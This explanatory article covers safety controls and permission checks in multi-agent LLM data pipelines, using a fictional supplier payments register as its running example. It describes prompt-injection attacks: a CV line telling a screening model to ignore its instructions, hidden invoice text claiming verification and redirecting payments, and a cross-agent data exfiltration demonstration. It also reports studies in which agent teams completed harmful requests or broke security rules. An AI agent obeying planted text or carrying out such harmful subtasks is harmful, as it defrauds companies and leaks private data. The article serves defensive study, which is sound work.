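# Safety Controls and Permission Checks in Multi-Agent Data Pipelines

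## What a multi-agent data pipeline is

A multi-agent data pipeline is a chain of AI agents that turns outside information into stored records. Some agents gather information, others verify it, and others write the result to a database, a report or another store. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan et al., 2026) describes data management as a common use of multi-agent systems in industry, in fields such as supply chains, financial monitoring and patient records.

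The safety problem comes from the step where the pipeline writes data. If a chatbot misreads a web page, one person gets a wrong answer, but a pipeline that makes the same mistake may change a record that other systems act on, for instance by paying money into the account it lists. Safety controls and permission checks are meant to stop the wrong value before it reaches the record.

### Agents, tools and context windows

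An agent is a language model that has a task and a set of tools and chooses its own steps as it works. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (2024) distinguishes agents from workflows, in which code fixes the path through the models and tools beforehand.

A tool is ordinary software that the model can call, such as a web search, a database query or a function that sends email. To call a tool, the model writes text in an agreed format that names the tool and its inputs. The surrounding program, not the model, runs the tool and returns the result as text, which the model uses to produce its next step. This loop repeats until the task is complete or the program reaches a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds.

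An agent's context window is the text from which its model predicts the next token. It holds the developer's instructions, the user's request, every web page the agent opens and every message from another agent. Anyone who wants to change the agent's behaviour, honestly or not, has to get text into that window, unless they can retrain the model or change its software.

### The supplier register

For example, a company might use three agents to maintain a payments database of its suppliers and their bank accounts. The Collector reads supplier websites and incoming invoices and extracts the details. The Checker compares those details with a public company registry. The Writer updates the database.

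Suppose the register lists a paper merchant, Halden Paper, with an account ending in 2086, and an invoice arrives with an account ending in 4417. The Collector opens the invoice with a document-reading tool, and the whole text enters its context window. The Collector then produces a short record with the company's name, registration number, address and new account number. This record enters the context window of the Checker, which looks up Halden Paper in the registry. The name, registration number and address match, so the Checker marks the record as approved. The record and the approval go to the Writer, which calls its database tool to replace 2086 with 4417. The next payment run sends Halden Paper's money to the new account.

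The registry in this example doesn't list bank accounts, so the Checker confirmed that Halden Paper exists and where its office is, but could not check account 4417. That number was copied from a PDF into the payments database and was approved along the way based only on the other fields.

It also crossed two handoffs. A handoff is any point at which one agent's output becomes another agent's input, by message, shared memory or stored file. Software documentation often uses the word more narrowly. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses it for moving control of a conversation to a specialist agent, and treats a manager that calls the specialist as a tool and stays responsible for the reply as a separate pattern. Tracing a wrong account number requires the broader sense, because text passes from one context window to another in both patterns.

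A single agent with all the tools could do the whole job. According to Microsoft's *AI agent orchestration patterns*, dividing the job among several agents simplifies each agent's instructions and lets developers test and debug each one separately. Division can also prevent any one agent from having access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and the power to act on the outside world all at once. OpenAI, however, advises developers to start with one agent, because splitting the job early creates more prompts and more places that need approval "without necessarily making the workflow better".

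### Three ways to arrange the agents

The Collector, Checker and Writer as described form a fixed chain, in which code sets the order and every record goes through the same stages. Microsoft's example is a law firm's contract software, where one agent picks a template, a second adapts the clauses, a third reviews the draft against regulations and a fourth rates its risks. Because the order never varies, a developer can put an ordinary program between two stages as a gate. A chain is weak because each stage builds on whatever the previous one produced. Microsoft advises against using one when an early stage may produce poor work and there is no reasonable way to keep later stages from processing it. That advice applies to a Collector that reads strangers' invoices, unless a good gate follows it.

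An orchestrator is an agent or program that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. In the setup that Naik and colleagues study, only the orchestrator sees the whole system, and each specialist has no information about the others. One specialist turns plain-English questions into queries in SQL, the standard database language, and another sends emails. This arrangement suits work whose steps nobody can list in advance. Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) announced stable support for an open-ended version, in which a manager agent draws up a plan, assigns the work, checks progress after each round and revises the plan when the team stalls. The developer chooses the participants and caps the number of rounds, stalls and restarts, and the manager agent decides the rest.

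In the fixed chain, the Checker always runs before the Writer because the code sets that order. An orchestrator asked to update Halden Paper's record in the register may call the Checker first, or it may go straight from the Collector's answer to the Writer. Unless the software around the agents enforces the check, whether it runs depends on a model's output.

Agents can also work without addressing each other, by reading from and writing to one shared memory, which engineers call a blackboard. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) expresses the context of agent *i* at time *t* as

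$$C_i(t) = F(P_i, q_i) \cup F(S, q_i)$$

Here $P_i$ is the agent's private memory, $S$ the shared memory, $q_i$ the agent's current query and $F$ the search that fetches matching entries. The agent uses both sets of results. If the Collector posts 4417 to the shared memory, the Writer's search for Halden Paper's account can retrieve it a week later, even though the two agents never exchanged a message. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) describes a system without private memories, in which agents communicate only through the blackboard. A language model acts as the control unit and selects which agents act next, and one agent detects contradictions.

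Contradictions are a persistent problem with shared memory, and the remedies that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists would have very different effects on the register. If the last write wins, the newest invoice always overwrites the old record. Keeping a history of all writes at least makes the old value, 2086, recoverable. Merging by confidence computes a weighted sum of the competing values, which may suit a sales forecast but is meaningless for an account number. Requiring *k* of *n* agents to agree looks stronger, but if all of them read the same invoice, the vote counts one source several times. Making the Writer the sole owner of the account field prevents other agents from changing it, but doesn't control what the Writer itself reads.

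Real systems mix these arrangements. The pipeline in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) is similar to the register. It has a Supervisor, a Researcher, a Validator and an Executor that acts on a database of email records. The four run in a fixed order but communicate through one shared state object. The Supervisor is plain code that doesn't call a model.

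### Why data can act as instructions

In each arrangement, text from outside ends up in some agent's context window next to the developer's instructions. Older software can keep the two apart. With a parameterised query, for example, the developer writes a database command with a blank for the user's input, and the database engine never interprets that input as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models have no equivalent, because a model only ever predicts the next token from the text so far, and nothing in that process inherently distinguishes instructions from data.

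Developers try to mark the difference by having software label each stretch of text with a role, such as "user", or "tool" for web pages and other external material. Text in the tool role should carry less authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) points to earlier studies that moved instructions from one role to another and often got the same output. This could mean that the model misidentifies the role, or that it identifies the role correctly but ignores how much authority it carries. The paper argues for misidentification and reports that the confusion predicts which attacks succeed. Under either explanation, the label only influences the model's prediction, whereas a parameterised query prevents data from being run as code.

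Prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing text in material that an agent reads, so that the agent follows it as an instruction. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV that tells the screening model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. This injection is indirect because the applicant has no access to the system and only plants text for it to read. In a direct injection, the attacker types into the model's input.

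The register is vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. An attacker might hide white text on the white page of an invoice, claiming that the registry check is complete and instructing the processing system to replace the account on file with 4417. If the Collector follows the hidden text, the record it sends to the Checker will contain a false claim of verification and perhaps the planted instruction.

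David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has, though he grants that marking external text makes attacks harder. Even with a lower success rate, a payments database is still at risk because a fraudster can keep sending invoices.

### The confused deputy

David C suggests treating a language model as a kind of confused deputy, a component that has legitimate authority and is led to use it for someone who lacks it. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was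 in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the debugging output destroyed the billing information.

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having both its own authority and that of the user who ran it, with no way to specify which it was using for a given file. The code was correct when it was written, but became incorrect when somebody added the directory permission. His remedy was the capability, a single reference that both identifies a file and authorises writing to it. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have made the compiler write to it.

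In the register, the Writer is the deputy. It may change accounts in the payments database, but the sender of an invoice may not. When a forged invoice leads the Writer to replace 2086 with 4417, the database receives a valid request from an authorised agent, and the forger benefits from the Writer's permission. Safin and colleagues describe the same pattern between agents, in which an agent with few privileges retrieves and summarises untrusted content, then forwards it to an agent with more privileges. The comparison with the compiler is limited because programmers could repair the compiler's design, whereas David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and proposes reducing the damage they can do instead of waiting for a fix.

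### Accidents, attacks and two old principles

Hardy does not report whether the user who named the billing file meant any harm, but the billing information was lost either way. Wrong values can likewise enter the register by accident or by attack. The Collector may copy 4417 as 4471, or pick up the account of another firm with a similar name. These are accidental errors, whereas a forged invoice is an attack because somebody chose the wrong value. Both kinds of wrong value arrive in the same field of the same record and cross the same handoffs, and the Checker approves them on the same irrelevant grounds. Snowflake's *AI Agent Security Explained*, a vendor's guide that offers no measurements, makes the related point that misconfigured access and weak validation can produce the same outcome as an attack.

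A control that works against mistakes may still fail against attacks. Many account numbers contain check digits, which let a program catch most copying mistakes with simple arithmetic. A fraudster's account number passes this test because the account is real. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that features for preventing mistakes do not amount to security. Unlike accidental errors, attacks can also improve with practice, and David C expects attackers to refine them over several attempts.

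Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege applies at every handoff. Each program and each user should have only the permissions that the job requires. They presented the principle mainly as a way to limit damage from accidents and errors, but it also limits attacks. A Collector without access to the payments database cannot change an account there, even if an invoice contains instructions to do so.

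Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. Even if the Writer had permission to change one record last week, the system must check again before it changes another today. The principle requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. This is hard in the register because the Writer makes the request to store 4417, but the number comes from whoever sent the invoice.

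## How dividing the work divides the risk

The principle of least privilege does not specify which permissions are dangerous in combination. Two rules of thumb from 2025 address this for a single agent, but both are harder to apply when several agents pass text to one another.

### Two rules for a single agent

Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three properties that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can plant text in the untrusted content that gets the agent to fetch private data and send it out. Even a tool that loads an image from a web address can send data out, because the address can contain stolen text. One connector for the code-hosting site GitHub had all three properties by itself. It could read private code, read public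 issues that anyone can file, and publish proposed changes that revealed the private code.

Removing any one property prevents the theft. Willison trusts this more than filters that vendors advertise as catching 95% of attacks. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past a filter, a fraudster who sent twenty invoices would get at least one through with probability $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

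The trifecta is about theft, but whoever forged the Halden Paper invoice has no need to get data out of the company. Changing one record is enough. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case by widening the third property. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
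- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

A new session means a fresh context window. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires supervision, either by a person who approves actions or by another reliable check. Meta's example is an email assistant that reads a spam message with instructions to forward the user's inbox. The developer could let the assistant read only trusted senders (leaving B and C), keep it away from real data (leaving A and C), or have a person approve each draft (leaving A and B). Meta adds that people may approve drafts blindly, and that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes.

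### A permission table for the register

An agent that maintained the supplier register alone would have all three of Meta's properties. Dividing the job gives this table:

| Agent | Reads untrusted text | Reads private data | Writes to the database | Sends outside | Meta's properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collector | Yes: invoices and websites | No | No | Yes: web requests | A, C |
| Checker | No | No | No | Only registry queries | C |
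| Writer | No | Yes: payments database | Yes | No | B, C |
| One agent for everything | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A, B, C |

Each of the three specialised agents passes the Rule of Two, and the Collector has no database tool, so an invoice cannot make it misuse one. But in the earlier example, account 4417 reached the payments database even though every agent stayed within its row.

The "No" in the Writer's first column is a mistake, because the Writer reads the Checker's message, which contains text that the Collector copied from an invoice. A developer who fills in the table from each agent's list of tools will make this mistake, because the Writer has no tool for opening invoices.

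### The reach of an input

A diagram makes the problem visible. Draw each agent as a node and each handoff as an arrow from the agent that produces the text to the agent that reads it. The reach of an input is then the set of all permissions that belong to agents its text can influence:

$$\text{Reach}(x) = \bigcup_{a \in D(x)} P(a)$$

Here $P(a)$ is the set of permissions of agent $a$. $D(x)$ is the set of agents that read input $x$ directly, plus every agent you can reach from them by following the arrows.

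In the register, the Collector reads the invoice and sends messages to the Checker, which sends messages to the Writer. If the messages are free text, $D$ contains all three agents. The invoice can therefore reach the permissions to fetch web pages, query the registry, read the payments database and change accounts, which are the same permissions the single agent had.

This calculation gives the worst case, since an agent may drop or ignore planted text. It also doesn't show whether an attacker can combine the permissions. The Writer can read the payments data and the Collector can send data out, so an attacker needs a route from the Writer back to the Collector to steal it. The fixed chain has no such route, so text planted in an invoice could change an account but could not export the database. An orchestrator that receives the Writer's reply and then gives the Collector a new task would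 create one.

In *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison describes a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor of an attack that crossed between agents in this way. Instructions in one-pixel type on a web page led the main agent in Google's Antigravity programming tool to collect passwords and code, then send them out through a separate browser agent.

If a developer removes the arrow from the Checker to the Writer, an employee can read the approved records instead, phone Halden Paper on the number already on file, and enter the account number she hears into a form for the Writer. The invoice then influences only the Collector and the Checker, so it can affect only which web pages are fetched and how the registry is queried. If she skips the call and copies 4417 from the Checker's report, the invoice can influence the Writer again through her. The developer could also keep the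 arrow and limit the message to fixed fields, which would stop a planted sentence but not a false account number.

Removing one arrow is enough here because the chain has only one path to the Writer. If the three agents shared a memory that all of them could read and write, each agent would have an arrow to each of the others, six in total. Removing the arrow from the Checker to the Writer would still leave the direct arrow from the Collector to the Writer. A chain of $n$ agents has $n-1$ arrows, while $n$ agents with a shared memory have $n(n-1)$.

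A company can draw the whole diagram only if it controls every agent in it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls this singular governance and distinguishes it from arrangements where several organisations' agents interact. If Halden Paper used its own agent to send invoices and answer queries, some arrows would start at a node that the company drawing the diagram could neither inspect nor change.

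### Secure agents in an insecure system

The reach calculation suggests that checking agents one at a time will miss some attacks, even if each agent has strong protection. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) calls a property compositional if a system has it whenever all of its agents do. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) used a design called CaMeL to test whether one security property is compositional.

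CaMeL protects an agent by dividing its work between two models. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a program that lists the tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted text. Planted text can therefore affect the values in the program but can't add steps to it. The CaMeL paper calls this control-flow integrity.

Researchers connected three CaMeL agents: an orchestrator, a database agent, and a notification agent that sent emails and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The orchestrator and the database agent followed the same programs as they did without the attack. But the orchestrator pasted the summary, with the planted instruction, into its request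 to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treats whatever the orchestrator sends as the user's request, so it added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove a general version of this failure, for systems in which agents call other agents as tools. They assume that for any agent, some request will make it run a tool and then put the result into its next call. Take an agent with a tool that returns untrusted data:

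1. If it has another agent below it, some request will make it pass the data down as part of an instruction.
2. If it has an agent above it, some request will make that agent collect the data and send it back down in a new instruction.

In both cases, untrusted data shapes an agent's plan. If this holds, no system with two or more agents and an untrusted source has control-flow integrity, even if each agent does.

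The proof shows that at least one dangerous request exists, but not that most requests are dangerous. In the researchers' own benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent. All the remaining successes crossed between agents in the way described. Protecting each agent also stopped the attack from OMNI-LEAK in all five trials. However, the register is closer to the dangerous case because its ordinary work is to put text from invoices into the next agent's instructions.

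### Exposure, false assurance and consequence

The Collector is the agent exposed to injection from outside, because it reads what strangers send. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that injections succeeded 43% of the time through tool outputs, which include the text of web pages and documents, and 31% of the time through messages between agents. A single agent is also vulnerable to injection through tool outputs, but it has no internal messages to attack.

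The Checker's risk is that it approves something false and the Writer acts on it. This risk is easy to miss in a permission table because the Checker can't change anything itself. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) compares how 18 models responded to forged documents and to unsupported claims from another agent. Models that were better at resisting the documents tended to be worse at resisting the claims, with a rank correlation of −0.76 on a scale from −1 to 1. A company that chose the Checker's model by testing it on forged invoices might end up with one that readily accepts the Collector's word that an invoice is genuine.

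The same paper warns that evidence can disappear at each handoff, and recommends passing on the original material together with an agent's output. If the Checker had the invoice, it could notice that the Collector had copied 4417 as 4471. But it would also have the attacker's raw text in its context window, including any instructions that the Collector would have left out.

The Writer's action redirects the money, but the Writer has the least information about where the account number came from. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) argue that when one agent prepares the inputs for a tool and another runs it, neither can check the whole operation as a single agent could. They don't measure how often this causes harm, and they drew up their list of threats with a generative AI model, then an expert reviewed it, so their argument is best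 read as a hypothesis.

### Does splitting roles limit the damage?

The case for splitting roles comes from operating systems. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) traces it to Provos and colleagues, who gave one process full access to sensitive functions and made less privileged processes go through a restricted interface. An attacker who took over a less privileged process would not control the whole system, as long as the interface was well designed.

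Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested this idea on an email assistant. They first ran 22,899 prompt injections against a single agent, and 649 of them made it send an unauthorised email. They then divided the job between a Reader, which saw the emails but could not send any, and an Actor, which could send emails but saw only the Reader's summaries. They repeated the 649 attacks on this and other designs:

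| Design | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 649 | 100% |
| Single agent with structured summaries | 92 | 14.18% |
| Reader and Actor | 2 | 0.31% |
| Reader and Actor with structured summaries | 0 | 0% |

Splitting the work had a far larger effect than the format of the summaries. But the 100% figure comes from Cheng and Tsao keeping only the attacks that had already beaten the single agent. A model's output varies between runs, so some of the 649 would probably have failed on a second attempt against the same agent. Nobody rewrote the attacks to survive summarising. Cheng and Tsao also work for the security vendor Trend Micro.

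Injected content also appeared in 63.7% of the Reader's summaries, so the attacker's text often reached the Actor without making it send an email. The same outcome can't be counted on to protect the register from a forged invoice, because the Writer is supposed to use the account number on the invoice, and the fraud succeeds without anyone following a planted instruction.

*Twin Agent* (2026) also separates an agent that explores untrusted material from one that acts, and limits how much the exploring agent can pass on as hints. Attacks succeeded much less often across three benchmarks, and the system kept much of its usefulness. The design has no formal guarantee, and allowing more hints made the system more useful but less secure.

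Dividing a task among agents can reduce privacy leaks in the final output while exposing data in shared memory and messages between agents. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) gave agents tasks involving sensitive records and counted a leak whenever data appeared somewhere the task didn't require it. Final outputs leaked in 27.2% of multi-agent runs, compared with 43.2% for single agents. Including shared memory and messages between agents raised the multi-agent figure to 68.9%. That total isn't directly comparable with the single-agent figure, because a single agent holds the same data in its own context window and has no internal messages to count. The internal leaks still matter to a company that logs those messages, since supplier accounts could end up in logs that more people can read than can read the payments database.

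### Does splitting roles hide the danger?

Splitting work among agents can leave each with less context and none responsible for the result, but the lost context need not make ordinary work worse. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided the tools in AgentDojo, a set of tasks for testing prompt injection, among specialised agents under an orchestrator. In the banking tasks, for instance, one agent read files and another made payments. Without attacks, five models completed an average of 71.0% of the tasks as single agents and 71.7% as teams.

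Dividing a task among agents can make harm harder to recognise. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to a single agent and to various teams that used the same model. On web-browsing tasks, a single agent based on GPT-4o completed 10% of the harmful requests. A team with an orchestrator and two specialists completed 38%, and also did slightly better on harmless tasks. The researchers attribute the higher figure to each specialist receiving a small step, such as filling in a form, without seeing what the steps added up to. A team with an orchestrator and one general executor completed only 5%, because the orchestrator refused more requests while planning.

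*Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison with up to five multi-agent designs. The table shows, for both studies, the percentage of harmful tasks that GPT-4o systems completed in full.

| Study | Benchmark | Single agent | Lowest multi-agent result | Highest multi-agent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagag and colleagues | BrowserART (web browsing) | 10.0 | 3.0 | 38.0 |
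| Hagag and colleagues | RedCode-Gen (writing code) | 9.4 | 14.4 | 42.5 |
| Hagag and colleagues | OS-Harm (desktop use) | 4.5 | 2.3 | 18.2 |
| Arora and colleagues | RedCode (running code) | 62.5 | 24.5 | 83.7 |
| Arora and colleagues | ASB (injected prompts) | 81.5 | 70.7 | 99.0 |
| Arora and colleagues | SafeArena (websites) | 46.0 | 15.9 | 33.6 |
| Arora and colleagues | AgentHarm (misuse of tools) | 57.3 | 19.0 | 65.9 |

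In five of the seven rows, the single agent falls between the best and the worst team. Every team did worse than the single agent on RedCode-Gen and better on SafeArena. How a developer divides the work therefore seems to matter more than whether they divide it. No arrangement was safest throughout. Hagag and colleagues compared three ways of connecting four specialists. A central orchestrator was the riskiest for web browsing, while a fixed chain like the register's was the riskiest for writing code and using a desktop.

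The results also depend on the model. GPT-5.4, a newer model, completed at most 3% of the harmful browsing tasks under any role division and none of the harmful coding tasks. Both studies put the harmful request, or the injected text, in the user's own prompt. The register's attacker sends an invoice instead, and Hagag and colleagues caution that planted text may interact differently with a system's design. Their explanation would still apply to a Writer that is told only to set Halden Paper's account to 4417, an instruction that looks like any other update.

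*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) says that agents in a team can criticise one another's work and recover from local errors, but that it becomes difficult to trace a decision to any one of them. Adding a supervisor means having to trust the supervisor instead. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) tested GPT-4o systems and found that a hierarchical team completed 96.8% of its tasks but followed the rules in only 38.5%, compared with 72.1% for a single agent. The paper suggests that each member of the team attended to its own sub-task, such as writing a database query, and none considered the whole security policy. A team whose agents had to debate decisions before acting followed the rules in 70.3% of tasks, almost the same as the single agent, but needed more rounds of messages.

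## How ordinary errors pass between agents and what a verifier catches

Suppose the Collector misreads 2086 as 2036 on a badly scanned invoice from Halden Paper and adds a note that the scan is unclear. Whether the next payment goes to the wrong place depends on what the other agents do with the misread number.

### How an error changes at a handoff

The misread number can go through several changes when the Checker handles it:

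- The Checker copies 2036 into its own message, and the error passes on unchanged.
- It copies the number but leaves out the note about the scan. The value is no more wrong than before, but the Writer has lost its only reason to doubt it.
- It merges the number with true facts that match the registry, so the record as a whole looks sound.
- It corrects the number, for instance by comparing it with an earlier invoice.
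- It introduces a new error, for instance by changing a correct postcode while tidying the address.

Notes and caveats are easy to lose when agents pass work to each other in messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls this part of a "coordination tax". A single agent keeps the whole history of a task in one place, while a team has to compress it into messages and loses some information each time.

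*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such changes happen to hallucinations, fluent claims that the evidence doesn't support. The researchers had chains of two or three language models write about ten topics, including photosynthesis, the Roman Empire and blockchain. Each model received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own version. The researchers split every answer into single factual claims and matched each claim to the most similar one in the next answer.

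| What happened to the claim | First handoff | Second handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claim corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Wrong claim weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| Wrong claim kept | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Wrong claim amplified | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Claim deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| True claim distorted or needlessly removed | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Claim changed in meaning | 2.1% | 1.3% |

The categories exclude true claims that stayed true. At the first handoff, the next model corrected or weakened about half of the remaining claims, and a third were as wrong as before or worse. At the second handoff, the share that were as wrong or worse fell to just under a quarter.

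### How false and true claims can both disappear

The main experiment had 500 chains, half with two models and half with three, which produced 1,250 answers. Jamshidi and colleagues gave each answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1. They compared every claim with a set of reference facts, asked a language model to judge the claim too, and averaged the results. In the three-model chains, the score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy, a separate measure of how well the claims agree with the reference facts, also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769.

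A revised answer can contain fewer false claims than the original and still be less accurate. Suppose one model describes Halden Paper as a paper merchant founded in 1962 with 400 employees. The date is right, but the number of employees is wrong. A second model has no support for either figure, so it writes that Halden Paper is a long-established paper merchant. This removes the false claim and lowers the hallucination score, but it also removes the correct date, so the answer matches fewer of the reference facts. Jamshidi and colleagues explain their result similarly, saying that later models corrected many errors but also left out valid details and replaced specific statements with safer, less informative ones.

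That trade-off may be acceptable in an encyclopedia article, but a payments database needs exact account numbers. A payment record that has become vague is useless even if nothing in it is false.

Part of the improvement also seems to come from which model wrote last. GPT-5.3's average score across the experiment was 0.418, the same as the average for all first answers. LLaMA-3-70B's was 0.272, the same as the average for third answers. The main experiment therefore appears to have used GPT-5.3 first and DeepSeek-V3 second in every chain, and LLaMA only third, in the longer chains. This means it can't separate the effect of a model's position from that of the model itself.

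Another experiment with the same three models in six orders helps to separate them. Chains ending with LLaMA scored 0.263 and 0.271, while those ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 scored higher at the end of a chain than at the start, so reading the earlier answers probably did help. But swapping the last model changed the score by about 0.06, a large part of the headline improvement of 0.15.

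### Why other studies find that errors grow

Kim and colleagues got less encouraging results when they compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web browsing, software engineering and planning in a game. All the systems had the same tools and total computing budget. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and the system merged their results at the end. In a centralised team, an orchestrator coordinated the agents and could check their work before it was merged.

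Independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are "trace-level": they describe errors in the step-by-step record of a run. They can't be ratios of wrong final answers, because even if a single agent failed only 6% of its tasks, a team that failed 17.2 times as often would fail more than 100% of them.

The effect on final results varied widely with the task. Centralised teams did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on planning, where each step depends on the ones before it. Extra agents also tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. That threshold is a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in the results.

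*From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted one false claim in the first agent's instructions in several systems and counted how many agents adopted it. In chains, the count rose one step at a time. The paper's model also predicts that an agent becomes more likely to adopt a claim as more of its neighbours repeat it. If each mention independently had a 20% chance of leading the agent to adopt the claim, the chance after three mentions would be $1 - 0.8^3$, or about 49%. This matters for a shared memory, where three agents may each post the same account number taken from one invoice.

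Errors can also accumulate when no agent makes another's mistake worse. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers $n$ agents that each handle a separate part of a task and make an error with probability $p$. If a single surviving error spoils the result, and errors are independent, the probability of failure is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

which is at most $n$ times $p$. Suppose three agents each fill in one field of a supplier record and get it wrong 4% of the time. About 11.5% of the records will contain an error. If a central agent detects 80% of the errors, each field stays wrong with probability 0.8%, and only 2.4% of the records contain one. The paper cites the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 alongside its own bound, but the bound is a ratio of failure probabilities, so the two are not directly comparable.

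These studies disagree less than they appear to, because they tested different kinds of work. The models in *Hallucination Cascade* wrote about well-known subjects such as photosynthesis, so a later model could often correct a claim using what it had learned in training. It could also see the original question and rewrite the whole answer. In the planning tasks, a mistake changed the starting point for the next step. Kim and colleagues note that voting among agents corrects errors on questions that a model answers in one go, while errors in longer tasks tend to cascade.

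The arrangement of the agents also matters, because agents in an independent team never see one another's work and so can't correct it. *From Spark to Fire* introduced the false claim through an agent's instructions, which probably gave it more weight than an ordinary error would have had. The studies also measure different things. An average over claims can improve even as the chance that a record contains at least one error rises.

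The register resembles the planning tasks more than the encyclopedia topics, because no model has learned Halden Paper's current account number in training. The Writer therefore can't recognise 2036 as wrong from general knowledge, and it builds on what it receives. The results for centralised teams suggest that a check before the final step is worth having, but how much it helps depends on which errors it can detect.

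### What a Checker removes from 10,000 entries

A verifier is an agent that judges whether another agent's output is correct or acceptable. The Checker is a verifier, and so is the Validator in Safin and colleagues' pipeline. Some invented but plausible numbers illustrate what a verifier can do for the register.

Suppose the Collector produces 10,000 entries, of which 400 (4%) are wrong. The Checker catches 80% of the wrong entries and mistakenly rejects 2% of the 9,600 correct ones. It therefore lets through 80 wrong entries and 9,408 correct ones.

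Now suppose the Checker relies on the same source as the Collector for some of its facts, and so can't catch 30% of the errors, or 120 of them. It still catches 80% of the other 280 and misses 56, so 176 wrong entries get through.

| | All errors visible | 30% of errors invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entries rejected | 320 | 224 |
| Wrong entries accepted | 80 | 176 |
| Correct entries rejected | 192 | 192 |
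| Correct entries accepted | 9,408 | 9,408 |
| All entries accepted | 9,488 | 9,584 |
| Share of accepted entries that are wrong | 0.84% | 1.84% |

The shared source more than doubles the error rate, although the Checker is just as good at judging the errors it can see. The company would have trouble noticing this from the Checker's output, because the drop in rejections could just as easily mean that the Collector had improved.

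The same calculation works for any set of rates. Let $p$ be the share of entries that are wrong at the start, $d$ the share of visible errors that the Checker catches, $r$ the share of correct entries that it rejects and $b$ the share of errors that it can't see. The share of accepted entries that are wrong is then

$$\frac{p\,[\,b + (1-b)(1-d)\,]}{p\,[\,b + (1-b)(1-d)\,] + (1-p)(1-r)}$$

Replacing the Checker with a better model might raise $d$ but would not change $b$. With $b$ at 30%, raising $d$ from 80% to 95% reduces the surviving errors from 176 to 134, and raising it to 100% would still leave 120.

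A second Checker has the same limitation. If it has the same rates and blind spot, it catches about 45 of the 56 visible errors the first one missed and leaves 131 of the 176 remaining errors. It also rejects another 188 correct entries, about four for every error it catches. If it used a different source that made all 176 errors visible, it would miss only about 35.

Jamshidi and colleagues describe a similar floor for long chains of models. In the simplest version of their equations, each model passes on a fraction $\alpha$ of the previous model's hallucination score, and an unclear question adds a fixed amount $\delta$ every time. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the score settles at

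$$\frac{\delta}{1-\alpha}$$

For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, it settles at 0.2 no matter how many models the chain has. The paper leaves estimating these values from data to future work.

The company registry has no bank accounts, so $b$ is 100% for the account number, which is worse for the register's Checker than either column of the table. An overall catch rate of 80% could come entirely from names and addresses. The company needs a separate catch rate for each field, especially the account number, because it determines where the money goes.

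### What makes a verifier independent

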